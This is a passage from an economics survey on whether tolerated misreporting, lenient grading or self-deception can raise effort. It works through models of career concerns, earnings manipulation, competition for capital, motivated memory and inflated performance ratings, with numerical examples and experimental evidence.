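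A decision-maker with market power could learn more by committing to an even lower weight, which is part of the case for changing the scoring rule. But an employer who also wants effort has a reason not to do this. Frankel and Kartik treat everything an agent does to raise his result as gaming in their main model, and they acknowledge that a decision-maker who values higher actions would want a higher weight than one who cares only about accuracy.

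A natural experiment in Brazil gives some evidence against the information-loss argument. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes admission exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students' scores was wider on the high-stakes exam, consistent with richer students preparing more for it. Yet the higher stakes made the scores more informative about how well students later did at college.

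This result is consistent with the theory if skill at preparing for a test also helps students at college. In one version of Frankel and Kartik's model, the decision-maker wants to predict a mixture of natural action and gaming ability. She should give the data more weight than the market would if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of the mixture, assuming the same responsiveness to incentives as in their main example. Skill at preparing for an exam could plausibly be that useful at college, but skill at altering answer sheets presumably isn't, so the Brazilian result is weaker evidence about miscoding than about test preparation.

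Outside the normal model, less informative results may not reduce effort. In an example from Rodina, an agent chooses low, medium or high effort, and succeeds with probability one third, one half or two thirds. A success suggests the most ability if employers think he chose medium effort. When employers see every result accurately, the only equilibrium is low effort. If they expect medium effort, success is so valuable that he chooses high effort instead. If they expect high effort, success is worth less and he chooses a lower effort. Recording half of all successes as failures reduces the reward for success enough that he no longer prefers high effort when employers expect medium effort, so medium effort becomes an equilibrium.

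Rodina proves that fully accurate results bring out the most effort under certain conditions, one of which is that harder work makes results more informative about ability. This condition holds for a difficult task at which anyone who shirks will fail, but not for a routine task at which anyone who works will succeed, because then only shirkers' results depend on their ability. The noise in his example comes from hiding successes, whereas agents who misreport usually hide failures. The example therefore shows only that the employer's loss of information needn't lower effort, not that inflation would raise it.

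### Competition on a proxy

The models so far assume that agents choose to inflate. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) adds selection, which can spread bad practices even if nobody decides to adopt them. It simulates agents who compete on a proxy for what society wants, such as scientists judged by their publications rather than true findings, or hospitals judged by patient numbers rather than patients' health.

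Like Kaarbøe and Olsen, Braganza represents the mismatch as an angle, here between the proxy and the goal. The cosine of the angle is the information in the proxy, or how much a practice devoted entirely to the proxy contributes to the goal. At 60 degrees, such a practice contributes half as much as one devoted entirely to the goal. At 90 degrees it contributes nothing, and beyond that it does harm.

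In each round, agents first adjust their effort according to their rank on the proxy. Those who rank too low may then be eliminated and replaced by the offspring of successful agents, who inherit their parents' practices, sometimes with slight changes. A laboratory that publishes many unreliable papers may therefore have more imitators than a careful one, even if all its members believe in their methods. Agents also care somewhat about the goal itself, and Braganza describes this as a wish to do one's job well.

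In the simulations, this process levelled off before all practices came to serve only the proxy. The final degree of corruption depended on how informative the proxy was and how strongly agents wanted to do good work. The intensity of competition affected how corruption developed over time. Effort was highest at intermediate levels of competition.

These results only partly support the view, since they suggest that honest work can survive alongside persistent corruption. They also depend on the assumption that people care about the goal, and the simulation can't show how much real scientists or doctors care. Braganza's "corruption" is also broader than misreporting. It covers any practice that favours the proxy over the goal, so a scientist who runs many small studies and reports each accurately can count as corrupt.

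### What the argument depends on

In the career-concerns model, misreporting reduces effort if doing more of one makes the other harder, or if some agents can inflate more than others. Whether the first condition holds depends on what discourages misreporting. Of the three parts of *k*, the trouble of misreporting is the most likely to take time away from teaching. An expected fine or a guilty conscience may be just as unpleasant for a teacher who prepared her lessons as for one who didn't. A teacher who forges thirty answer sheets by hand has less time to teach, while one who changes a single number in a spreadsheet has about as much as before. The easiest kinds of misreporting may therefore displace the least work in this way, though they may also be the most common.

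Effort could also make misreporting easier. A teacher who knows her pupils' work well can probably invent more convincing answers for them, which would make γ negative. Several models in which exaggeration raises effort rely on a link like this.

The conditions are different when the evaluator sets the reward herself. In the ministry's case, effort halved even though the teachers were identical and neither activity raised the cost of the other. If the cost of doing both activities again includes γ*ab*, the best bonus remains 0.5 per point whatever γ is, and effort is 0.5/(1 + γ). Effort returns to 1, its level without inflation, only when γ falls to −0.5. An employer who chooses the bonus can therefore ignore the problem only if effort greatly reduces the cost of inflation, whereas in the career-concerns model with identical agents it is enough that effort doesn't increase that cost.

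All these calculations also assume that every extra point earns something. With a single good mark, as in the two-signal model, *k* limits the incentive to work even if effort and misreporting don't make each other harder. Paying for each point would remove that limit, but it would also give teachers who had already passed a reason to keep inflating scores.

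## The case that tolerated misreporting can raise effort

In the model with one teacher, changing a bad signal costs her *k* whether or not she worked, and being able to change it never makes her work harder. Some economists have considered cases where misreporting is easier for people who worked, or benefits them more. The ability to misreport then becomes one of the rewards of working, and an evaluator who eliminates it may get less effort or have to pay more for the same effort.

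### When only hard workers can correct bad luck

A teacher who works still gets a bad signal one year in five, perhaps because half the class had flu. This signal is a false negative, since it suggests that she shirked. Suppose that a teacher who worked can turn it into a good mark at a cost of *k* by showing a lenient grader a year of marked homework. A teacher who shirked can't do this, because she has no marked homework to show. As before, *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4 and *c* = 2, with money in hundreds of euros.

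As long as *R* exceeds *k*, a teacher who works now always ends up with a good mark. She nets *R* − 0.2*k* − 2 and a shirker gets 0.4*R*, so she works if

*R* ≥ (2 + 0.2*k*) / 0.6.

With honest marks, *R* had to be at least 5. The table gives, for each case, the smallest reward gap that makes her work and what that gap means for the ministry and for her.

| | Reward gap needed | Expected pay if she works | What she keeps after her costs |
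|---|---|---|---|
| Honest marks | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correction, *k* = 1 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 1.47 |
| Correction, *k* = 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Correction, *k* = 4 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1.87 |

Correction reduces the bonus the ministry needs whenever *k* is below 5. But the ministry then pays a working teacher the bonus every year instead of four years in five, so her expected pay falls below the honest level of 4 only if *k* is below 2. At *k* = 4, for example, the bonus is smaller but her expected pay is higher. The teacher is worse off whenever the bonus falls, because the smallest bonus that makes her work leaves her with 0.4*R*, the same as she would get by shirking, and *R* is now lower.

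The smaller bonus is enough because marks are now more informative about effort. Suppose half of all teachers work. With honest marks, 67 percent of teachers with a good mark worked, as did 25 percent of those with a bad one. If only workers correct their marks, 71 percent of teachers with a good mark worked and none of those with a bad one did, so a bad mark proves that a teacher shirked. If everyone corrects, all marks are good and carry no information. If only shirkers did, just 44 percent of teachers with a good mark would have worked, so a good mark would be evidence of shirking.

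The argument still holds if shirkers can correct bad signals, as long as doing so costs them enough. Suppose each correction costs a teacher who works 1 and a teacher who shirks *s*. Once the bonus exceeds *s*, both correct every bad signal, and a larger bonus again makes no difference to whether they work. Working then saves 0.6*s* − 0.2 in expected correction costs. This must cover the effort cost of 2, so *s* must be at least 3.67. If *s* is lower, no bonus will make a teacher work.

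### A contract that separates workers from shirkers

In many jobs, an idle employee can alter a figure as easily as a diligent one can. *Lying to Speak the Truth* (Povel and Strobl, 2022) shows that an employer may still be able to tell them apart. In the paper's model, manipulation is equally hard for every manager, but the contract makes it worth more to a manager who worked.

The board of directors first sets the manager's pay and decides how strict the firm's financial controls are, which determines how burdensome manipulation is for her. The manager, who privately knows how burdensome effort is for her, then chooses whether to work. Next, the accounting system produces a preliminary report, a noisy forecast of the firm's cash flow. She sees it first and can turn a bad report into a good one. The cash flow arrives later and is either high or low. Povel and Strobl assume that strict controls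 cost the firm nothing, so the board never tolerates manipulation merely to save money on controls.

In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a high cash flow is 5/6 if the manager works and 1/6 if not. The preliminary report is right 7/8 of the time. Suppose that manipulation doesn't harm the firm and that the board wants every manager whose effort cost is at most $100,000 to work.

If the board prevents manipulation, it can ignore the report, because it will see the cash flow anyway and an honest forecast would reveal nothing more about effort. The paper's formulas then give a payment of $150,000 for a high cash flow. A manager who works expects $125,000 and one who doesn't expects $25,000, and the difference is just enough to compensate the manager for the effort.

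If the board permits manipulation, it pays about $146,900, but only if both the report and the cash flow are high. A manager with a bad report therefore gains from changing it only if the cash flow turns out high. If she worked, the chance of that is 5/12, so a good report is worth about $61,200 to her. If she didn't, the chance is 1/36, and a good report is worth about $4,100. The board therefore sets its controls so that manipulation costs her $4,100. Managers who didn't work then leave bad reports alone, while those who worked turn every bad report into a good one. Expected pay falls to about $122,400 for a manager who works and $21,400 for one who doesn't.

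This saves the board 2 percent on the first manager and 14 percent on the second. Because effort is now cheaper, the board also pays for slightly more of it. If effort adds half as much to the expected cash flow as it costs the most reluctant manager, the share of managers who exert effort under the best contract rises from 12.5 to 14.1 percent.

Separate bonuses for a good report and a high cash flow would not have this effect, because a good report would then be worth the same to every manager. The reward for the report has to depend on the cash flow that follows. Povel and Strobl suggest that a firm could pay the bonus when the report comes out and claw it back if the cash flow disappoints. They cite a finding that the share of large American firms with clawback provisions rose from under 1 percent in 2000 to over 60 percent by 2013. They also prove that it is never best to have idle managers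 manipulate, or to have hard-working ones manipulate only some of the time, since either would make the report less informative about effort.

In Sun's model of earnings management, shareholders tolerate some manipulation because they can't get effort without it. In Povel and Strobl's model, shareholders could prevent manipulation for free but choose not to. Whether permitting it is the right choice depends mainly on how much damage the manipulation causes. In the full model, manipulation sometimes turns a high cash flow into a low one, for example because the manager cuts useful spending to improve a quarterly figure. With the probabilities above, shareholders always prefer to permit manipulation if it ruins fewer than about 17 percent of high cash flows, and never do if it ruins more than about half. In between, they permit it only if effort is moderately productive. When effort is more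 productive, shareholders want more managers to work, and every manager who works may manipulate and cause this damage.

The saving also depends on what the report measures. In *Internet Appendix for “Lying to Speak the Truth”*, Povel and Strobl analysed a version in which the report is direct evidence of effort, as a pupil's test is for a teacher, so an honest report is already useful. Suppose the report is right 80 percent of the time, effort guarantees a high cash flow, and an idle manager gets a high cash flow half the time. If effort costs a manager $100,000, the expected pay needed to make her work is about $114,000 without manipulation and $125,000 when the board permits it, although she keeps less in the second case after paying for the manipulation herself. An idle manager's pay falls from about $14,300 to $12,500, so the total wage bill falls only if the board wants fewer than one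 manager in seven to work. Similarly, the teacher whose correction costs 4 has a smaller bonus and a larger expected income.

Chief financial officers commonly say in surveys that they manage their reported earnings, and they seem to think this is good for the firm. Povel and Strobl cite this as a sign that manipulation can be benign, but an executive who was only protecting his bonus would presumably say the same. Their model makes a sharper prediction, that managers who work harder manipulate more, but nobody has a good measure of managers' effort to test it. The model also predicts more manipulation where incentives are weak, but the studies they review disagree about whether stronger incentives go with more manipulation, less, or neither.

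They make a better point about share prices, which tend to fall when a firm's manipulation comes to light. Investors then learn that the manager worked, but also that the original report was bad. With the probabilities above, the bad news outweighs the good. So the share price can fall even if the contract was good for shareholders when they agreed to it.

### Rivals whose effort is visible

*Competing for Capital* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2017) studies agents who compete for something only one can have, such as two start-ups seeking money from the same investor. Each start-up first chooses the quality of its project, *z*, which is the probability that the project is good. Quality costs *z*²/ρ, so a larger ρ makes it cheaper. The investor sees both choices, perhaps from the size of each research team.

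Each start-up then picks a strict or lenient auditor, which sets the share *m* of bad projects that will get a good report. The investor sees this choice too. Good projects always get good reports. Finally, the projects turn out good or bad, the reports arrive, and the investor backs the project that seems more likely to be good, tossing a coin if they seem equal. A good project is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth 0. Being chosen is worth 1 to a start-up, whether its project is good or bad.

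If the law requires honest reports, a start-up with quality *z*₁ facing a rival with quality *z*₂ wins with probability ½(1 + *z*₁ − *z*₂). An extra unit of quality adds ½ to its chance of winning and costs 2*z*/ρ. Setting these equal gives

*z* = ρ/4.

Without such a law, a start-up may be honest anyway. Suppose its rival is honest. If one project is good and the other bad, exaggeration makes no difference, because the investor identifies the good project either way. If both are bad, a start-up that exaggerates wins for certain instead of half the time. If both are good, it loses for certain instead of winning half the time, because the investor trusts its good report less. Honesty is therefore best if two good projects are at least as likely as two bad ones:

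*z*₁*z*₂ ≥ (1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂), which simplifies to *z*₁ + *z*₂ ≥ 1.

When the two qualities add up to less than 1, no fixed pair of reporting policies is stable. If both start-ups exaggerated equally, either could become slightly more honest and win whenever both had good reports. If one were clearly more credible, the other would do best to report every project as good and win whenever its rival's report was bad. The more credible one could then relax its standards and still be more credible. In equilibrium each start-up randomises over how strict an auditor to hire, so that its rival can't anticipate the choice. The one with higher quality exaggerates more, because the investor starts out more optimistic about it. Its overall chance of winning is *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂).

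If the rival's quality is *z* and the start-up matches it, an extra unit of quality now adds 1/(4*z*) to its chance of winning. This is more than ½ whenever *z* is below ½. Setting it equal to the cost, 2*z*/ρ, gives

*z* = √(2ρ)/4.

In the symmetric equilibrium, both start-ups choose ρ/4 and report honestly if ρ exceeds 2. Otherwise they exaggerate and choose √(2ρ)/4, which is higher than ρ/4 for every ρ below 2. When good projects are rare, honest reports often leave the investor choosing at random between two failures. If she can't trust the reports, she relies more on the quality she can see, so visible quality is worth more to the start-ups.

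At ρ = 1, permitting exaggeration raises quality from 0.25 to 0.354 and the investor's expected payoff from 0.4375 to about 0.56. With perfectly honest reports, the same rise in quality would increase her expected payoff by about 0.14, to about 0.58. False reports sometimes lead her to back a bad project, which lowers that figure by only about 0.02.

The investor gains at the start-ups' expense. Each start-up still wins half the time but spends twice as much on quality, so its payoff falls from 0.4375 to 0.375. Together they lose 0.125, slightly more than the investor gains. Like the teacher who may correct her marks, they would be better off if the evaluator insisted on honesty.

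### When nobody can promise to be honest

This result seems to depend on start-ups being bound by a reporting policy they chose before they knew how their projects had turned out. A start-up with a bad project would like to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. If start-ups could do this, every report would be good and the investor would ignore them all.

Boleslavsky and colleagues show that quality would then rise further. Without reports, the investor backs the project with the higher visible quality, and the contest becomes an auction in which the losing bidder also pays. If ρ is 1 or less, each start-up randomises its quality between 0 and √ρ, and the investor's expected payoff is 0.8√ρ. The table compares the three cases at ρ = 1.

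| | Average quality | Investor's payoff | Each start-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Reporting policies chosen in advance | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Uninformative reports | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |

So the investor does not need the start-ups to commit to anything. But the start-ups now spend everything they expect to win, and together they lose far more than she gains. If ρ is above 2, the start-ups report honestly even when they are allowed to exaggerate, so permitting exaggeration makes no difference to her. She would still gain by ignoring reports. At ρ = 3, for example, honest reporting leads to a quality of 0.75, while both start-ups would choose 1 if they knew she would ignore their reports.

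### Unequal rivals

When two unequal start-ups can both exaggerate, the weaker one raises its quality more than the stronger one does in this model, though one might expect it to give up. If ρ is 1 for one start-up and 0.5 for the other, permitting exaggeration raises the stronger one's quality from 0.25 to 0.35 and the weaker one's from 0.125 to about 0.25. However, Boleslavsky and colleagues say that with unequal rivals the investor may no longer do better by ignoring reports than by reading exaggerated ones.

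They also considered a large number of start-ups whose ability, ρ, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an investor who can fund a fixed share of them. Quality costs *z*²/(2ρ) here, half as much as before. If she can fund fewer than half, all reports are honest whether or not she requires honesty, because she would reject a project over even a small doubt.

Suppose instead that she can fund 68 percent of projects. If start-ups must report honestly, she funds every good project and spends the rest of her money on 60 percent of the bad ones. Because bad projects are funded so often, start-ups have little reason to invest in quality, and only 20 percent of start-ups produce a good project. If start-ups may exaggerate, she funds every project that seems at least 80 percent likely to be good. The ablest 36 percent of start-ups raise their chance of a good project to 80 percent and then report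 every project as good. The others choose lower quality and exaggerate only to the point where a good report still implies an 80 percent chance. About 54 percent of all start-ups then receive funding and have a good project.

The most able start-ups are therefore the least credible, so candour suggests lower ability. Boleslavsky and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why hedge funds, which supposedly attract more skilled managers, are more secretive than mutual funds. Hedge funds may also have other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding a trading strategy from competitors.

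### Where tolerance stops working

Tolerating misreporting can raise effort if misreporting is easier or more beneficial for those who performed well, or if the evaluator can see effort. Otherwise, it reduces effort. Povel and Strobl's board can't see effort, so it needs a contract under which managers benefit from manipulation only if they worked. The investor needs no such contract because she sees quality directly.

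It is easy to check this for the two start-ups. Suppose the investor can't see *z*, and both start-ups report the same share *m* of bad projects as good. An extra unit of quality then helps a start-up only by making a good report more likely, and a bad project would have got a good report with probability *m* anyway. The gain from extra quality falls from ½ to ½(1 − *m*), and the start-ups choose

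*z* = (1 − *m*)ρ/4.

With ρ = 1 and half of bad projects reported as good, quality falls from 0.25 to 0.125. If all bad projects get good reports, quality falls to zero, but the same reporting would give an investor who could see quality her best result. Boleslavsky and colleagues expect their findings to hold if the investor has precise enough evidence of effort, but they don't work out how precise that evidence must be.

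*Grading Standards and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) models schools that compete to place their graduates by investing in teaching and by choosing how to grade. When grades reveal less, employers rely more on the quality of the school, so schools invest more in teaching. But according to an article about this research on the economics website VoxEU, strict grading leads students to work harder. An employer can find out how good a school is more easily than how hard a particular student worked there. Lenient grading may therefore improve teaching but lead students to study less, and whether graduates end up knowing more depends on which effect is larger.

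Boleslavsky and colleagues argue that an evaluator who can see effort may still have reason to tolerate misreporting, because she can't always pay for effort directly. She may recognise good work without being able to prove it in court, so she can't write a contract about it. In some of their examples a contract would be illegal. A company can't pay an analyst to follow its shares, for instance, and a fund can't pay a money manager for her client's business.

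Even without such a contract, the investor may be able to let the start-ups share in her success. If a start-up gains from being chosen only when its project is good, it has no reason to exaggerate, and it chooses a quality of 2ρ/(ρ + 4). At ρ = 1 this is 0.4, and the investor gets 0.64, more than the 0.56 she gets by tolerating exaggeration from start-ups that gain from being chosen whether or not their projects are good. Tolerance does better only if ρ is below about 0.5, where high quality is very hard to achieve. At ρ = 0.25 it gives her 0.28, compared with 0.22 when the start-ups share in her success and 0.12 when they don't share in it but must report honestly.

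To tolerate exaggeration, the investor must also resist auditing. At ρ = 1, once the start-ups have chosen a quality of 0.354, she could raise her payoff from 0.56 to 0.58 by auditing both projects before she decides. If audits are free, she will be tempted to do so every time, and start-ups that expect her to audit will choose a quality of 0.25.

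## The case that generous misreading keeps people working

Unlike an agent who miscodes a signal for an outside evaluator, someone who misreads her own results misleads herself. This is puzzling because accurate beliefs should lead to better decisions. One explanation is that a person who sees her failures clearly may give up on work that was worth doing.

### Hiding bad news from a later self

Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, treat a person as a series of selves who want slightly different things because each gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. In autumn, a teacher may sincerely want to work hard the following spring. When spring comes, the work is immediate and the reward is still months away, so she is tempted not to bother.

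Suppose success is worth 10 to her, effort costs 4, and she can't succeed without effort. If she works, she succeeds with probability θ, which depends on her ability. In autumn she wants her spring self to work if 10θ is more than 4, so θ must exceed 0.4. In spring she gives the future reward a weight of only 0.7, so she works if 0.7 × 10θ is more than 4, which means θ must exceed 0.571. If θ is between these values, she will give up in spring even though in autumn she wanted to carry on.

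A trial test in autumn brings either bad news or none. θ is 0.5 after bad news and 0.9 otherwise. After bad news, working is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to the autumn self but 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 to the spring self. The autumn self therefore has a reason to keep the bad news from the spring self.

Bénabou and Tirole assume that people can, with some trouble, change the chance that they will remember something, for example by dwelling on praise or avoiding reminders of a failure. People can also explain bad news away when it arrives. A researcher who gets a harsh review may look for evidence that the reviewer has poor taste.

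The spring self knows about this habit. If she remembers no bad news, she has to consider that there may have been some. Suppose bad news comes half the time and she misreads all of it. Her belief in spring is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7,

which is above 0.571, so she always works. She isn't fooled on average, because 0.7 is her true average chance of success. She works after bad news because she can no longer tell the bad years from the good ones.

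If bad news comes 90 percent of the time, misreading all of it leaves her with a belief of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. That is too low, and she gives up even in the good years. If she misreads only a share *m* of the bad news, her belief when she remembers none is

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9*m* × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.9*m*),

which stays at or above 0.571 as long as *m* is no more than about 51 percent.

But it is hard for her to stop at 51 percent. Suppose the trouble of misreading lowers her payoff by 0.1. After bad news, getting the spring self to work is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 to the autumn self, so if a clean memory always led to work, she would misread every time and the clean memory would stop being convincing. In equilibrium she misreads 51 percent of the bad news, and with a clean memory she works only one time in seven, which is just often enough to make misreading worth the trouble. Overall she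 works 8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if she couldn't misread at all.

### How doubt spoils good news

Bénabou and Tirole find that the same person can end up either facing the truth or constantly denying it, and that denial can leave her worse off. A small change to the example shows how. Bad news still comes half the time and misreading still costs 0.1, but the effort now costs either 4 or 6, with equal probability, and she learns which only in spring.

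Suppose first that she is honest with herself. When she remembers no bad news, she believes θ is 0.9 and works at either cost. If she misread bad news just once, her trusting spring self would also work at either cost. She would gain 1 if the cost was 4 and lose 1 if it was 6, so misreading wouldn't be worthwhile, and she stays honest.

Suppose she always misreads bad news. Her belief is then always 0.7, so she works if effort costs 4 but not if it costs 6. Her doubts keep her from working when the cost is too high, which makes misreading safe, so she carries on misreading. But the doubts also make her give up in good years when the cost is 6 and working would have been worth 9 − 6 = 3. Averaged over all years and judged from autumn, honesty is worth 2 to her and denial at most 1.5. Charles Darwin seems to have preferred honesty. He immediately wrote down every fact that went against his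 results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

The model also explains how most people can overrate themselves without being wrong on average. In the first version of the example, if bad news comes 60 percent of the time and everyone misreads it, everyone believes θ is 0.66. Sixty percent are too optimistic and the rest are too pessimistic.

### Hopeless tasks

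Misreading may also keep people working on things they should abandon. If the bad news had meant that θ was 0.3, working would lose the teacher 1 on average. But when bad news comes half the time, full misreading would leave her with a belief of 0.6, and she would keep working. An autumn self who understood the news wouldn't hide it, because she would want to give up too. But she would have to distinguish discouraging news from decisive news before explaining it away.

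Misreading is useful only if θ is between 0.4 and 0.571. Below that range she should stop, and above it she would work anyway. If she gave the future a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the range would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.444, and if she gave it full weight, the range would disappear. The argument is therefore about people with fairly serious willpower problems. Bénabou and Tirole quote a review of psychological research in which Leary and Downs found that people with high self-esteem are more likely to persevere after a failure but also sometimes persist at unsolvable tasks.

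Confidence can also reduce effort. If the reward depends only on passing, a teacher who is sure her class will pass may work less. She might then do better to play down her past successes, a strategy psychologists call defensive pessimism. The example rules this out by assuming she can't succeed without effort, but many real bonuses depend on a pass mark that a good class might reach anyway.

### When confidence improves performance

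Misreading may have a benefit that doesn't depend on weak willpower. Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, consider a lawyer who argues less well when he is anxious and gets anxious when he remembers losing. After a loss, he sometimes decides that the circumstances were unusual, perhaps because the jury was biased, and doesn't count it. He isn't choosing to deceive himself and doesn't realise that his record is distorted.

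If he really wins a share ρ of his cases and dismisses a share γ of his defeats, the share of wins he remembers is

ρ / (ρ + (1 − γ)(1 − ρ)).

Suppose he would win 60 percent of cases if he remembered only wins and 36 percent if he remembered only defeats, with his chances rising in a straight line between the two. A win is worth 1. To take a case he has to give up other work, which is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. He takes the case if he thinks his chance of winning is higher than that amount. In the long run his beliefs and results settle at these levels:

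| Defeats he dismisses | Wins he expects | Wins he gets | Average gain per case offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 0.112 |
| Half | 69% | 53% | 0.125 |
| Nine in ten | 93% | 58% | 0.109 |

Dismissing half his defeats makes him better off, even though he now takes some cases he should refuse. If he dismisses nine in ten, he wins more often but is slightly worse off than if he had counted them all.

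Compte and Postlewaite prove that when confidence improves performance, at least a little bias always makes people better off in the long run. For example, a lawyer with accurate beliefs is almost indifferent about the cases he only just refuses, so he loses very little if bias leads him to take a few of them. But the extra confidence improves his chances in every case he takes.

The evidence that confidence has this effect is less direct. Compte and Postlewaite cite experiments in which people did worse on tests after the experimenters made them anxious about a stereotype, and others in which a film clip or sad statements changed people's mood and slowed their reactions or speech. These experiments changed how people felt at the time, not how they remembered their past performance. Compte and Postlewaite say that only about half of the work they review supports their specific assumption.

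Unlike the teacher in spring, their lawyer also has to remain unaware of his bias. They contrast him with someone who sets his watch fast to avoid being late, but soon learns to allow for it because he keeps seeing the correct time. A lecturer whose talk meets with silence gets no such correction, and can decide that the audience was tired. Working in a team makes it even easier to explain away a bad result, because there are other people to blame.

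Even clear feedback may not be enough to correct people. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly in tournaments at work and learned how they ranked each time. They tended to remember their past results as better than they were, and to predict better results than they went on to get. Managers with rosier memories made more overconfident predictions. This fits Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer better than a teacher who fully discounts her good memories, whose predictions would be right on average. The study doesn't show that the managers worked harder because of what they had forgotten.

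### Supervisors who give the benefit of the doubt

Supervisors can also be generous when they rate employees. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) cites a finding that 60 to 70 percent of employees receive one of the top two grades on five-point scales. In the paper's model, a manager who wants to be accurate still inflates ratings because she feels worse about rating someone too low than too high.

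In their example, a manager called Alice has employees whose competence averages 50, with a standard deviation of 8. Her impression of each employee contains noise with a standard deviation of 6. Barry seems to be a 60 and Bob a 40. Alice knows 36 percent of the variation in her impressions is noise, so her best estimates are 56.4 for Barry and 43.6 for Bob. But she considers underrating someone six times as bad as overrating him, so she raises each rating until there is only a one in seven chance the employee deserves better. This adds 5.1 points, and she rates Barry at 61.5 and Bob at 48.7. The extra points are strictly miscoding, since Alice knows her best estimates are lower.

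The two adjustments affect effort differently. Because Alice allows for luck, an employee who performs one point better raises his rating by only 0.64, which weakens his incentive to work. The 5.1 points go to everyone, so they don't change what an employee gains by working harder, and an employer who expects them can offer less pay for any given rating. But the firm in this model also uses ratings for decisions such as whom to train, and inflated ratings are less useful for that. Managers inflate ratings less when less money is at stake, so the firm ties pay less closely to ratings, which leads employees to work less. If the firm used ratings only to set pay, Alice's leniency wouldn't reduce effort.

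Golman and Bhatia assume that employees care about their pay but not about whether it disappoints them. *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in Rome that tested whether disappointment matters. In it, 84 people, mostly students, counted the 1s in tables of digits. For the first ten minutes, each person earned a small amount per table. Each then received a target for the next 40 minutes, set at 90 percent of their earlier pace, with a reward of €6.60 for reaching it.

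Before starting, participants said whether they would do the task under each of three contracts, knowing that a random draw would decide which one applied. Under the fair contract, the computer paid the reward to everyone who reached the target and nobody else. Under the severe contract, it wrongly refused the reward to 80 percent of those who reached the target. Under the lenient contract, it paid everyone who reached the target and also 80 percent of those who didn't. About half the participants also received €5.28 whatever they did.

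In the notation of the earlier models, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0 under the severe contract, and *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.8 under the lenient one. In both cases working adds (*p* − *q*)*R* = 0.2 × €6.60 = €1.32 to expected pay, so someone who cared only about expected pay would make the same choice under either. The participants didn't:

| Share who chose to work | Fair | Severe | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
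| No fixed payment | 82.5% | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| Fixed payment of €5.28 | 90.9% | 54.5% | 70.5% |

Marchegiani and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Someone who works under the severe contract will probably be disappointed, whereas under the lenient contract she is certain to get the reward if she works and risks disappointment only if she doesn't. They note that regret would have the same effect, since people who work can go unrewarded only under the severe contract.

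The experiment supports leniency only if errors are unavoidable, because both kinds of error reduced effort. It also kept *p* − *q* constant, which a generous supervisor usually won't do. Take the earlier teacher, with *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4, *R* = 10 and an effort cost of 2. If her head teacher reads half of all bad signals as good, *p* rises to 0.9 but *q* rises to 0.7. Working now adds only 2 to her expected pay instead of 4, which just covers her effort. If the head teacher is any more generous, a teacher who cares only about money will stop working. The head teacher can avoid this only if she can tell bad luck from idleness. Marchegiani and colleagues do, however, cite one field study by Bol of a large Dutch bank, where lenient ratings seemed to improve employees' performance up to a point.

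### Who gains when a worker is overconfident

If misreading makes people keener to work, an employer can pay them less. Foschi and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers*, show how this depends on what a worker is overconfident about. Suppose the same teacher thinks she will get a good signal with probability 0.95 if she works and 0.45 if she doesn't. She believes that working raises her chances by 0.5 instead of 0.4, so a bonus of 4 is enough to make her work, compared with 5 if her beliefs were accurate. Net of her effort, she gets 0.8 × 4 − 2 = 1.2 on average, less than the 1.6 she would have got by shirking.

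If she instead thinks the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.55, she is still overconfident, but she underestimates how much difference working makes. Her employer then has to offer about 6.7 to get her to work, which is more than a teacher with accurate beliefs would need, and she ends up better off than that teacher.

Foschi and Santos-Pinto also consider workers who put too much trust in their own judgment of how well a project went. Such misplaced trust seems common even among experts. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a survey in which chief financial officers gave ranges they were 80 percent sure would contain the year's stock market return. The ranges contained it 33 percent of the time.

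In the model, the firm and the worker each form a private opinion of the work that neither can prove. The firm could save money by always claiming that the work was poor. To keep the firm honest, the contract has to make it lose something that nobody receives whenever it reports poor work and the worker disagrees. A worker who is too sure of his own opinion expects the firm to share it more often than it will. If his bias is large enough, the firm does best to promise high pay when both say the work was good and lower pay when only the firm does. This contract wastes less on disagreements. With a moderate bias, both can end up better off, but with a severe one the firm gains at the worker's expense.

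### When others overrate an agent

When others overestimate an agent's ability, her incentives may weaken even if she knows her true ability. In Echenique and Li (2025), *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, a school decides how carefully to assess a student, and employers reward her as in the career-concerns model. Careful assessment makes her results less noisy, which gives her more reason to study. The school and the employers have a fixed, mistaken belief about her average ability, so when her results don't fit it, they revise their estimate of how much her studying achieves.

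Suppose, in a simple version, that each unit of study actually adds one unit to the student's results, while studying reduces her payoff by half the square of the amount she studies. The school chooses an assessment intensity *h* between 0 and 1, which reduces its own payoff by *h*², and each unit of study it thinks she does adds 1 to that payoff. If everyone has accurate beliefs, the school sets *h* at 0.5 and she studies 0.5 units.

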